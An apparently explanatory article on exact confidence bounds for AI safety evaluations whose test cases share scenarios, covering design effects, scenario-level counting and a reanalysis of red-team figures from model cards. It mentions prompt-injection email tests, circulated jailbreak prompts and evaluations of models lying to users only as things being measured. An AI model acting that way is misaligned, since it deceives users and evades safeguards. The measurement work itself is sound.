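# Exact confidence bounds for safety evaluations whose test cases share scenarios

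## What an exact bound assumes, and what shared scenarios change

A safety evaluation runs an AI system on a set of test cases, scores each as a pass or a failure, and reports the failure rate. The cases are only a sample, so the observed rate could be low by luck. A confidence bound accounts for this by converting the number of failures into an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the evaluation were repeated many times, this limit would fall below the true rate in only a small, stated share of repetitions. The exact binomial bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, is a common choice when there are few or no failures because it holds at any sample size.

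The guarantee depends on test cases being independent, and in safety evaluations they often aren't. Inventing a realistic test situation takes more work than varying one, so evaluators tend to write a modest number of situations and derive many test cases from each. A system that mishandles one variant will probably mishandle others like it. An *item* is one scored test case. A *scenario* is the situation, template or task from which several items come, and a *cluster* is the set of items that share a scenario. Clusters are treated as independent of one another, but items within a cluster are not.

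### The bound for independent items

Suppose a system fails x of n independent items that all have the same failure probability p. The chance of exactly k failures is the binomial term C(n,k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound U is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would have a chance of exactly 5 percent:

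P(X ≤ x, when p = U) = 0.05

If the true rate were above U, a result this good would occur less than one time in twenty, so the evaluator rules those rates out.

With no failures in 100 items only one term remains, (1 − U)^100 = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95 percent. With 2 failures in 100 there are three terms and a computer has to search for the root, which is 6.16 percent. (At that rate the chances of zero, one and two failures are 0.17, 1.14 and 3.69 percent, and they add up to 5.) Software usually skips the search and reads the answer off a beta distribution, since its quantiles solve the same equation:

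U = the 95 percent quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

For 2 failures in 100 items, that is Beta(3, 98). If every item fails, U is 1. Bayesian statistics also uses Beta distributions as priors, which causes some confusion. Here the quantile is only a way to compute the limit and encodes no prior belief, as *RubricWorld* (2026) notes. That paper uses these bounds to decide whether to accept edits to an AI grader's instructions.

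The bound holds at every sample size because its proof uses no large-sample approximation. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying systems of AI agents, proves this for the lower limit, and the proof for the upper limit mirrors it. If the true rate is p, the upper limit falls below p only when the observed count is so low that the chance of that count or a lower one is under 5 percent. Let c be the largest such count. The upper limit is below p exactly when the evaluation produces a count of c or lower, and the chance of that is under 5 percent by construction.

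Because failures come in whole numbers, the exact bound often falls below the true rate well under 5 percent of the time. Take 100 items and a true rate of 4 percent. One failure already gives a bound of 4.66 percent, so the bound is too low only when nothing fails, which happens 1.7 percent of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, count this conservatism against the method. They simulated small evaluations and preferred either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an approximate formula from 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small evaluations, also recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail data. But Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and safety evaluations mostly deal with rates near 0 or 1. For 0 failures in 100, the one-sided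 95 percent Wilson limit is 2.63 percent. If the true rate is just above that, the chance of seeing no failures is 6.9 percent, so the limit is too low more often than the intended 5 percent. The exact bound is about a third of a percentage point higher here but is too low at most 5 percent of the time, which seems a fair tradeoff for a safety claim.

When there are no failures, U is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. This is the rule of three, familiar from drug safety, where trials often record no cases of a particular side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) treats a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion, while *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* finds the rule in the medical literature by 1975 and calls its origin unknown. *Systematic reviews of adverse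 effects* limits the rule to samples above 30. The rule always errs on the high side. At n = 30 it gives 10 percent where the exact bound is 9.5 percent, and at n = 10 it gives 30 percent where the exact bound is 25.9 percent. Medical texts tend to describe 3/n as the upper end of a 95 percent interval. That is right for a one-sided limit, but an exact interval that splits its 5 percent error between both ends has an upper end near 3.7/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a general expression for other confidence levels, and at 99 percent the 3 becomes 4.6.

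Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the bound to AI safety benchmarks. If 520 prompts produce no harmful outputs, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57 percent. Getting the bound below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean results, a figure that *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms from a detector of machine-written text. That paper also says the calculation can fail if an auditor decides when to stop by looking at the results, which requires a different procedure, or if documents share an author or descend from the same prompt, because they may not be independent.

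### Thirty scenarios with ten items each

An evaluation of an email assistant might use 30 scenarios, each with a different malicious instruction hidden in a message. Its designers make 10 items from each scenario by varying names, wording and attachments. If the assistant passes all 300 items, the exact bound for 0 failures in 300 items is 0.99 percent.

Now suppose the assistant fails every item in 1 percent of possible scenarios and no item in the rest. Its true item failure rate is 1 percent, just above the bound. The probability that a draw of 30 scenarios contains none of the weak ones is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. A limit that should fall below the true rate at most 5 percent of the time therefore does so in about three repetitions out of four, because the value used for n was wrong, even though the arithmetic was correct.

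Most real evaluations fall between independence and the extreme where all test cases in a scenario pass or fail together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures where an evaluation falls in that range. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that lies between clusters, which here are scenarios. For pass-or-fail items, if the failure probability varies across scenarios with mean p and variance σ², then ρ = σ²/(p(1 − p)). It is 0 when every scenario has the same failure probability and 1 when the cases in each scenario either all fail or all pass.

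The design effect, a measure that Leslie Kish set out for survey sampling in 1965, converts this correlation into lost precision. It is the variance of an estimate under clustering divided by the variance that the same number of independent items would give. For clusters of m items the formula follows from counting pairs. Each item has variance p(1 − p), and any two items in the same cluster have covariance ρp(1 − p). A cluster contains m items and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its failure count is mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent items would give mp(1 − p), which leaves

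design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

and the effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. For the email assistant with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and the effective sample size is 300/1.9, or about 158. When clusters differ in size, the average size in place of m gives a reasonable approximation.

Even a correlation of ρ = 0.1 can make the bound of 0.99 percent miss more than twice as often as it should. If scenario failure rates follow a beta distribution with that correlation and a mean of 1 percent, a run of 300 items has a 12 percent chance of producing no failures, compared with 4.9 percent under independence. Kaur recommends this beta-binomial model over putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula because the design effect describes the variance of an estimate, while the formula requires a whole number of independent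 trials.

Measured correlations vary enormously:

- *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, derives about 45 questions from each underlying rule. Across 30 models ρ averaged 0.90. The design effect was about 40, and the effective sample size came to about 130.
- *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. There ρ was 0.258 and the 2,400 answers had the precision of 407.
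- *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) used the 14 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro as clusters and looked at score differences between neighbouring models. The median ρ was 0.001, but with some 859 questions per subject the median design effect was still 1.88.

Evaluators therefore need both ρ and the cluster size, and the formula predicts precision well when they know both. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) estimated ρ on pilot data from a mathematics benchmark and a programming benchmark, then compared the predicted precision with the precision on held-out results. The predictions were typically within a few percent, provided they used the actual sampling plan and, for the programming tasks, at least two code repositories.

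### Three claims from one table of results

In a variant of the email example, 6 of the 300 items fail, four in one scenario and one in each of two others. A reader might take these results as evidence about any of three quantities.

The first quantity is the item failure rate across all the scenarios the designers could have written, estimated at 2 percent. In general, this rate depends on whether the average weights scenarios or items equally, but here every scenario has 10 items, so the two averages agree. The second is the scenario failure share, the proportion of scenarios in which at least one item fails. Three of the 30 scenarios had a failure, so the estimate is 10 percent, and an evaluator can bound this share by counting scenarios instead of items. The third is the failure rate the assistant would have over an unlimited number of new items from these same 30 scenarios. The estimate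 is again 2 percent, but its uncertainty is different because none of it comes from the choice of scenarios.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, benchmark accuracy concerns a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy concerns a broader population of similar questions.

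The distinction matters most when an evaluator buys more data. Running the same scenarios again is easy, and the item count climbs quickly. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of an average score in a way that shows what the extra runs achieve. In the notation above, with S scenarios and m items from each, the variance is

(p(1 − p) − σ²)/(Sm) + σ²/S

The left-hand part is noise within scenarios, and it vanishes as m grows. The right-hand part comes from the draw of scenarios, and m does not appear in it. (Substituting σ² = ρp(1 − p) gives back the design effect.) With a true rate of 2 percent and ρ = 0.1, the standard errors in percentage points are:

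| Design | Items | Rate over the population of scenarios | Rate in the scenarios tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 scenarios, 10 items each | 300 | 1.11 | 0.77 |
| 30 scenarios, 100 items each | 3,000 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 300 scenarios, 10 items each | 3,000 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Testing ten times as many items from the same scenarios cut the error for the tested scenarios by two thirds and the error for the population by a quarter. Further repetition could not bring the population error below 0.81. Repetition also doesn't make the estimate of the scenario failure share more precise, because the estimate still rests on 30 scenarios. It does change the quantity being estimated, since a scenario in which 1 percent of items fail shows at least one failure just under 10 percent of the time with 10 items and 63 percent of the time with 100.

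Repeated sampling is still the right design for some questions. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) computes Clopper-Pearson intervals from repeated samples of a model's output, and these intervals converge on the true probability with more samples. It is a mistake to assume the same precision for situations nobody sampled. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and reports a sample size of one million. For repeated runs of coding problems, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) recommends computing intervals by resampling whole problems and never by pooling runs.

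Most safety claims concern the population of scenarios, since a developer who calls an assistant resistant to malicious instructions does not mean only the 30 that were tested. Even then, the population includes only scenarios like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result places no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking test conditions to deployment.

### Clustered standard errors, and why they vanish at zero

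Survey statisticians and social scientists corrected for clusters long before anyone evaluated a language model. In AI evaluation the usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, which brought over the clustered standard error from the social sciences. The recipe is to subtract the overall mean score from every item's score and add up these deviations within each cluster. If the totals are D₁, D₂ and so on, and there are n items in all, then

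SE = (1/n) × √(D₁² + D₂² + …)

When scores within a cluster are positively correlated, their deviations add up and the squared totals grow. When the scores are unrelated, the deviations largely cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a clustered error of 1.34 points against a naive 0.44, which implies a design effect of about 9. The clustered error was 1.88 times the naive error on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times on the reading test RACE-H. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, later showed that a standard random-effects model reproduces Miller's formula when items within a cluster are interchangeable, and found ratios of about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 in simulations with increasingly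 strong clustering.

The formula suits benchmarks with hundreds of clusters and middling scores, but safety tests often have neither. If no item fails, every score equals the mean, so every deviation, every D and the standard error are zero. The interval then runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that 300 items without a failure had proved that the system never fails. The ordinary formula √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate, also gives zero in this case, so clustering is not the cause.

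The clustered formula still gives too low an upper limit when there is one failure. With 1 failure in the 300 email items, its upper limit is about 0.87 percent, while the exact bound is 1.57 percent even under full independence. With only one failure, no cluster can contain two, so correlation within clusters does not show up in the formula, whatever the true ρ may be.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the clustered formula on simulated data sets of 3 to 100 items and found that its intervals covered the truth less often than their stated level. The exact and Wilson intervals, which ignore clusters, also fell short. Only a Bayesian model with a term for clusters reached the right coverage, but the comparison favoured it somewhat because the main simulation drew its data from the same prior that the model assumed. *Who Gets Named* reports Wilson intervals in general and Clopper-Pearson bounds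 where the count is zero. Switching methods this way avoids the collapse at zero but still doesn't account for dependence between items.

### Noninferiority

An evaluator may want to replace a full evaluation with a cheaper one that uses, say, fewer items or an AI grader instead of people. The replacement is acceptable if it is not much worse. A noninferiority test therefore takes as its null hypothesis that the cheaper method *is* worse, by at least a margin Δ that the evaluator fixed before seeing the data and can defend on substantive grounds. The evaluator rejects that hypothesis, and claims noninferiority, only if the whole confidence interval for the loss in performance lies below Δ. Bioequivalence studies of drugs apply the same logic in both directions. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the standard test, whose null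 hypothesis is that the ratio of the two products' average exposures lies outside 0.80 to 1.25. An ordinary significance test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is no difference, and failing to reject it may only mean that the sample was small. Suppose human graders catch 18 of 20 planted failures and an AI grader catches 16 of a separate 20. The difference is not significant, but a rough 95 percent interval for the AI grader's loss runs from −12 to +32 percentage points, so the data cannot exclude a catch rate 30 points lower than that of people. As Krishnamachari notes, a nonsignificant result is consistent both with equivalence and with too little data. If the 20 failures came from four scenarios, an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider.

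## No failures in twenty independent components

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a tool that looks for faults in an automated decision policy. The policy runs in a simulator, and the tool receives only summary records of its behaviour. Such a tool can report a fault where there is none, which Zhu and Chang call a false admission. They ran the tool on fault-free data from 20 components of the policy, and it reported no faults. With 0 failures in 20, the exact one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 13.91 percent. This is below the 20 percent tolerance they had fixed before the run, so the result met their safety criterion.

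A component is a block of the policy that covers one time quarter, one inventory half and one market third, so there are 24 components (4 × 2 × 3). Zhu and Chang refitted the policy at each of three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations of component and demand level. For each combination, the tool compared 15 batches of records with a reference and reported a fault only if at least 14 of them differed from it by more than a preset amount. The tool skipped combinations where the policy had left too few records, which removed 17 at the first check and one more at the second. The remaining 54 came from 20 components, and the other four components had no usable records at any demand level.

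Here the component plays the part of the scenario, and its combinations with the demand levels (three at most) are the items. Both of the paper's bounds are easy to recompute:

- 20 components: 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.91 percent
- 54 combinations: 1 − 0.05^(1/54) = 5.40 percent

Zhu and Chang chose the component as the unit for the safety claim before the run, and they report the 5.40 percent only descriptively. That seems right, because a tool that misreads one block of the policy could easily misread it at all three demand levels. They also don't treat the main experiment's 3,456,000 simulated episodes as independent units.

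Independence between the components is still an assumption. They all belong to one policy, and the simulations used 2,400 random seeds for 21,600 batches of test data, so different components probably shared some random events. Fourteen independent components with no false admissions would have been enough for a tolerance of 20 percent, but one false admission in the 20 components would have raised the bound to 21.6 percent, above that tolerance.

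### Counting failed scenarios

The same approach works for any evaluation with shared scenarios. The evaluator marks a scenario as failed if any item in it fails, counts the failed scenarios, and applies the exact bound to that count with the number of scenarios C as the sample size. If the designers drew the scenarios independently from some population, every draw has the same chance of producing a failed scenario, so the count is binomial and the exact bound covers the scenario failure share.

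It also covers the item failure rate, provided that rate weights scenarios equally. For a randomly drawn scenario, let F be the fraction of its items that fail, and let A be 1 if at least one item fails and 0 otherwise. If nothing fails, F and A are both 0. If something fails, A is 1 and F is at most 1. So F never exceeds A, and the same must hold for their averages over the population:

item failure rate = average of F ≤ average of A = scenario failure share

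Call the item failure rate θ, the scenario failure share q and the computed limit U. Whenever U is below θ it is also below q, so

P(U < θ) ≤ P(U < q) ≤ 0.05

This argument holds however the items within a scenario relate to one another. They can be independent, they can be identical copies, or they can be negatively related, with one failure making the next less likely. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to estimate an intraclass correlation.

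For the email assistant with 30 scenarios of 10 items each, a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 9.5 percent, compared with 0.99 percent when the 300 items were counted as independent. In the variant with 6 failed items spread over three scenarios, 3 of the 30 scenarios count as failures, and the bound is 23.9 percent. The exact bound for 6 failures in 300 independent items would be 3.9 percent.

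A limit of 23.9 percent is high for an observed rate of 2 percent. Much of the gap comes from the any-failure rule, which treats a scenario with one bad item out of ten as if all ten were bad. The bound is therefore loose when failures are rare and scattered across scenarios. If items were independent and failed 1 percent of the time, an evaluation with 30 scenarios of 10 items would have about three failed scenarios and a limit near 24 percent. With 100 items per scenario, about 19 of the 30 scenarios would contain a failure, and the extra testing would raise the limit to well above 70 percent.

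An evaluator can avoid this by choosing one item at random from each scenario before the run and applying the exact bound to those items alone. Each chosen item fails with probability θ, and the items come from separate scenarios, so the bound is valid. In the email variant, one scenario has four failed items out of ten and two others have one each. Therefore 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 48.6 percent, of all possible choices would contain no failures and give a bound of 9.5 percent. But this method discards nine tenths of the results, and the bound depends on the draw, which tempts people to draw again. Methods that use the number of failures within each scenario are better.

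### Why a clean result can't support a lower limit

When no scenario fails, the limit can't be improved without an assumption about how items in the same scenario depend on each other. The worst case is perfect correlation, where the items in a scenario either all fail or all pass. F and A are then equal, the item failure rate equals the scenario failure share, and testing a second item in a scenario gives no new information.

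No rule that holds for every kind of dependence can report an upper limit V smaller than U after a clean run. If a system has perfect correlation within each component and a true rate θ between V and U, its chance of a clean run is (1 − θ)^C. That chance would be exactly 5 percent if the true rate were U, so it is more than 5 percent at the smaller rate θ. After every clean run the rule would report V, which is below θ, so it would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

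For example, suppose a rule gives an upper bound of 5 percent whenever a system passes all 30 scenarios. A system that fails every item in 6 percent of scenarios would still pass all 30 in 15.6 percent of runs, and the bound would then be too low.

Near-perfect correlation does occur. Zhu and Chang also tested an alarm that signals the need for a new reference when the data change. They ran it on 45 fault-free batches, 15 at each demand level, and it went off in all 15 at low demand, none at medium demand and 14 at high demand. (They don't count these as false alarms, because the reference came from medium demand and the alarm was meant to detect the difference.) An evaluator who had tested only medium demand would have computed an upper bound of 18.1 percent on the alarm rate, but the alarm went off in 29 of the 30 batches at the other two levels. The 45 batches amount to roughly three pieces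 of evidence about how the alarm behaves as demand varies.

An assumption about the correlation can lower the upper bound a great deal. If scenario failure rates follow a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a clean run on the 300 email items gives an upper bound of about 1.4 percent instead of 9.5 percent. But a clean run can't test the assumption, because it contains no failures whose clustering could be measured. The correlation has to be estimated from other data, perhaps from an earlier version of the system that did fail. Measured values in AI benchmarks range from 0.001 to 0.90, so a value borrowed from an unrelated test is unreliable.

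### When failing scenarios hold more items

The proof requires every scenario to have equal weight. Many evaluations instead divide the number of failed items by the total number of items, which gives a scenario with 100 items twenty times the weight of a scenario with five. If the large scenarios are the ones that fail, the bound can be badly wrong.

Suppose 5 percent of scenarios have 100 items each and fail all of them, while the other 95 percent have 5 items each and pass them all. The scenario failure share is then 5 percent. An average scenario contributes 0.05 × 100 = 5 failed items and 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 passed ones, so the item-weighted failure rate is 5/9.75, or 51 percent. A draw of 30 scenarios contains no failures 21 percent of the time, and the evaluator then reports a limit of 9.5 percent. With one failed scenario the limit is 14.9 percent, and it would almost never reach 51 percent.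 The limit correctly bounds the scenario failure share, but the evaluator is wrong to use it as a bound on the item-weighted failure rate.

This worry is realistic. Evaluators often write more variants of a situation once they notice that a system struggles with it, so larger components tend to fail more, which is the harmful direction.

If size and failure are unrelated, the two rates agree and there is no problem. Otherwise a cap on scenario size gives a usable correction. When no scenario has more than M items and the average scenario has m̄, the failed items per scenario average at most M × q, so

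item-weighted failure rate ≤ (M/m̄) × scenario failure share

The evaluator multiplies the bound by M/m̄. For scenarios of 8 to 12 items with an average of 10, the factor is 1.2. In the extreme example, the factor is 100/9.75, or about 10, which rightly makes the corrected limit too high to be useful.

Zhu and Chang's components also differ in size, because some had usable records at fewer than three demand levels. The 20 components have 54 combinations, an average of 2.7 each out of a possible 3. Multiplying 13.91 percent by 3/2.7 gives an upper limit of 15.5 percent on the false admission rate when combinations are weighted equally, which is still below the 20 percent tolerance. The correction is unnecessary if every scenario has the same number of items.

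### How many scenarios a claim needs

A clean run supports the claim that fewer than a proportion p of scenarios fail if the exact bound is no higher than p. That requires (1 − p)^C ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

C ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.10 the right-hand side is 28.4, so the evaluation needs 29 scenarios. If one scenario fails, no formula this simple exists, but a computer can find the smallest C at which the chance of zero or one failures is at most 5 percent.

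| Claim about the scenario failure share | Scenarios needed if none fails | Scenarios needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 percent | 14 | 22 |
| Below 10 percent | 29 | 46 |
| Below 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1 percent | 299 | 473 |

The table doesn't include the number of items per scenario because the bound doesn't depend on it. With 20 scenarios, this method can't support a claim below 10 percent, whether the evaluation has 200 items or 200,000. The design of Zhu and Chang's simulator imposes the same kind of limit, because the policy has only 24 components. Even if all 24 had been usable and had no failures, the bound would have been 11.7 percent.

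In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, a preregistered study of agent logs, Leong (2026) found 0 failures in 58 trials, which gives a Wilson upper limit of 6.2 percent. Counting the 16 scenarios behind those trials instead raises the limit to 19.4 percent, so Leong withdrew the claim to meet a 10 percent bound.

The middle column gives the smallest design that could succeed, so planning around it is risky. Suppose the true scenario failure share is a tenth of the claimed limit, say 1 percent for a claim of 10 percent. A design that allows no failures then succeeds about three times in four. Allowing one failure raises that to more than nine times in ten but requires roughly 60 percent more scenarios. For a system expected to be good but not perfect, the extra scenarios are probably worth writing.

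The evaluator has to choose between the two designs in advance. Suppose the evaluator instead starts with 59 scenarios, stops if none fail, and adds another 34 if exactly one fails. If the true share is 5 percent, no scenario fails in the first stage 4.8 percent of the time, and the second stage leads to the claim another 2.6 percent of the time. The chance of making the false claim is then about 7.5 percent, even though each stage uses a correct entry from the table.

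### Scenarios with different failure probabilities

So far we have assumed that scenarios are drawn at random from a population, but many evaluations use a fixed list. A team might write 30 scenarios by hand, or include five from each of six categories, and want to make a claim about that list. Some scenarios are harder than others, so each has its own probability of failure, p₁, p₂ and so on. The number of failed scenarios then no longer follows a binomial distribution. The natural quantity to bound is the average of these probabilities, p̄.

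With no failures the exact bound still works, and the proof is short. The chance of a clean run is the product of the chances of passing each scenario. A product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal, so

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_C) ≤ (1 − p̄)^C

A misleading clean run is less likely when scenarios differ in difficulty. If 30 scenarios each fail 10 percent of the time, the chance of a clean run is 4.2 percent. If 15 of them never fail and the other 15 fail 20 percent of the time, the average failure rate is still 10 percent, but the chance of a clean run drops to 3.5 percent.

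For other counts, the argument relies on a theorem that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1956. Among all sets of C independent trials with average probability p̄, the chance of c or fewer failures is largest when the probabilities are equal, as long as c is at least one below the expected count, Cp̄. *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* (Mattner and Tasto, 2014) proves that, at confidence levels of 75 percent and above, the exact upper limit after c failures is at least (c + 1)/C for any c up to C − 2. So if the limit falls below p̄, then c + 1 is less than Cp̄ and Hoeffding's condition holds. The chance of such a low count is then no greater than in the binomial case, where it is at most 5 percent.

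The argument no longer holds when all but one of the scenarios fail. If 19 of 20 scenarios always fail and the last fails about 94.9 percent of the time, the average failure rate is just above 99.74 percent, the exact upper limit after 19 failures in 20. The last scenario passes 5.12 percent of the time, and the limit is then slightly too low. Mattner and Tasto showed that this miss rate never exceeds 5.13 percent, however many scenarios there are, but adding scenarios doesn't bring it down to the intended 5 percent.

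*What can a quantum network promise about the entangled pairs it delivers?* (Rajpal and Mattarock, 2026) gives the corrected rule for upper limits, with a short proof from Hoeffding's theorem. With C independent components, the ordinary exact limit applies for up to C − 2 failures. The limit becomes 1 − 0.05/C at C − 1 failures and 1 at C failures. For 19 failures in 20, the correction moves the limit from 99.74 to 99.75 percent. Rajpal and Mattarock found that the uncorrected limit had a miss rate of up to 5.1 percent for 64 trials.

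The exception hardly matters for upper limits, because no one will certify a system that failed 19 of its 20 scenarios. It matters slightly more for lower limits, where it occurs at one failure. A red team that finds exactly one failure in 20 fixed scenarios should state a minimum failure rate of 0.05/20, or 0.25 percent, instead of the ordinary exact limit of 0.256 percent. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) derives the best possible one-sided limits for every confidence level, including levels below 75 percent, where the limits for other failure counts can also need correcting. Mattner and Tasto proved that two-sided exact intervals need no correction at confidence levels of 50 percent or higher.

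The error is small. R. A. Agnew noted in 1974 that the one-sided limits aren't fully valid for unequal probabilities. Mattner and Tasto list three later papers that claimed the limits were fully valid, and trace the mistake to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's article.

Zhu and Chang's components are closer to a fixed list than to a random sample, since the 24 blocks make up the whole policy. If the components are treated as fixed, Hoeffding's theorem justifies 13.91 percent as an upper limit on the average chance of a false admission across the 20 they could test. Individual components could be much worse than the average, because one clean check of a component, by itself, rules out only false admission rates above 95 percent.

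The average also leaves out the four components without usable records. This does little harm here, because the tool returns no result for those components and so can't report a false fault in them. Leaving out scenarios from a safety evaluation because they crashed or were hard to score is riskier, since a deployed system may still encounter those situations. If 20 of 24 listed scenarios have no failures and the other four are unscored, the worst case is that all four would have failed. The limit for the full list is then (20 × 0.1391 + 4)/24, or 28 percent, which exceeds a tolerance of 20 percent.

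## Four flagged prompts out of 328 in a model card

Anthropic released the language model Claude 2 in July 2023 with a model card, a developer's document describing a system and its test results. In one safety test, the model's responses to four of 328 held-out prompts were judged more harmful than a standard refusal. In her reanalysis, Kaur treats each prompt as an independent trial and computes a two-sided 95 percent exact interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the rate per prompt. The one-sided upper bound is 2.77 percent.

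However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the card gives only the number of prompts with a bad response. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment concerns the rate per response. Kaur concludes that nobody can recover that rate from the card. She also notes that on one of the four prompts, about half of the model's responses were bad. With an overall rate near 1 percent, this suggests strong correlation within prompts.

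What a reader can infer depends on how prompts were flagged, which Kaur does not specify. If one bad response in five was enough, the four flagged prompts had between 4 and 20 bad responses, or 0.24 to 1.22 percent of all responses. If a flag required a majority, each flagged prompt had at least three bad responses and each of the other 324 could have had up to two, so the total could be anywhere from 12 to 668, or 0.7 to 41 percent.

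Under the one-is-enough rule, the four flags are the number of prompts with at least one failing response. Prompts are the scenarios here, and responses are the items. The failure rate per response can't exceed the rate per prompt, so the upper limit of 3.09 percent applies to both. The card may therefore allow a bound on the rate per response, though Kaur is right that it doesn't allow an estimate.

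The bound also requires the prompts to be independent. Gizmodo reported at the time that the set included common jailbreaks, which are prompts that people circulate online to get around a model's restrictions. If several of the 328 prompts used the same jailbreak for different requests, those prompts share a scenario, and 328 is too large a sample size for the bound.

### What developers disclose

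In a preliminary review of nine disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate. That result must be the 4 of 328, since the Claude 2 card is among the nine. None of the nine describes the dependence between test cases. In its launch announcement for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses in an internal red-team evaluation, but a reader can't compute a bound from that ratio without the counts behind it.

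Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, several of which would have settled the questions about Claude 2. A developer would state the trial unit, the number of trials, the number of failures in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, and an estimate of the intraclass correlation or an upper limit on it. The trial unit also matters when the prompts aren't fixed in advance. An expert red-teamer may send a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the previous replies. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Another field records how often the same procedure succeeds against a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, because finding no failures is weak evidence if the procedure rarely detects the capability when it is present.

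The template has fields for two upper bounds, the exact bound on the raw counts and a bound that models the clustering. Including the raw bound seems risky, because it is the smaller number and people will quote it. A field for the number of failures in each scenario would help, since those counts are enough to compute any of the bounds described below.

More recent disclosures involve larger tests. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in 2026, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying to the user. The unit here is the session, but a bound also depends on how many distinct situations the sessions came from. If a behaviour never appeared in 4,100 independent sessions, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.07 percent. If the sessions came from 100 situations, the bound that holds under any dependence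 between sessions from the same situation would be 2.95 percent.

### Three failing scenarios out of thirty

The any-failure method from the previous section does as well as possible when nothing fails. Once some scenarios fail, it wastes information, and other methods can do better. To compare them, we use an invented evaluation with 30 scenarios of 10 items each. One scenario fails on all 10 items, one on 2 and one on 1, and the other 27 have no failures, so 13 of the 300 items fail, or 4.3 percent.

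The exact upper bound for 13 failures in 300 independent items is 6.8 percent. That bound isn't valid here because 10 of the 13 failures came from one scenario. A standard estimate of the intraclass correlation from these data is 0.78, which makes the design effect about 8. The clustered standard error is 3.3 percentage points, and adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate gives an upper limit of 9.8 percent.

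That limit accounts for clustering but relies on a normal approximation that isn't justified for 30 scenarios with rare failures. Suppose a system fails every item in 10 percent of scenarios and none in the others. The clustered limit falls below the true failure rate of 10 percent whenever zero or one of the 30 scenarios fails, which happens in 18 percent of evaluations.

The any-failure method gives 23.9 percent, as it did for the email variant with three failed scenarios. A better method would give less weight to scenarios with one or two failures, without assuming anything about how items within a scenario depend on each other. As before, F is the fraction of a scenario's items that fail, and θ is the average of F over the population of scenarios.

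### Drawing one item from each scenario

As with the email assistant, drawing one item at random from each scenario and applying the exact bound to those 30 items gives a valid limit, at the cost of nine tenths of the data. In the invented data the fully failed scenario always contributes a failure. The scenario with 2 failures contributes one with probability 0.2, and the scenario with 1 failure does so with probability 0.1. So the draw has

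- 1 failure with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent, for a bound of 14.9 percent
- 2 failures with probability 26 percent, for a bound of 19.5 percent
- 3 failures with probability 2 percent, for a bound of 23.9 percent

Two evaluators with identical results can therefore report different bounds. Fixing the random seed before the run at least stops anyone from redrawing until the bound looks good.

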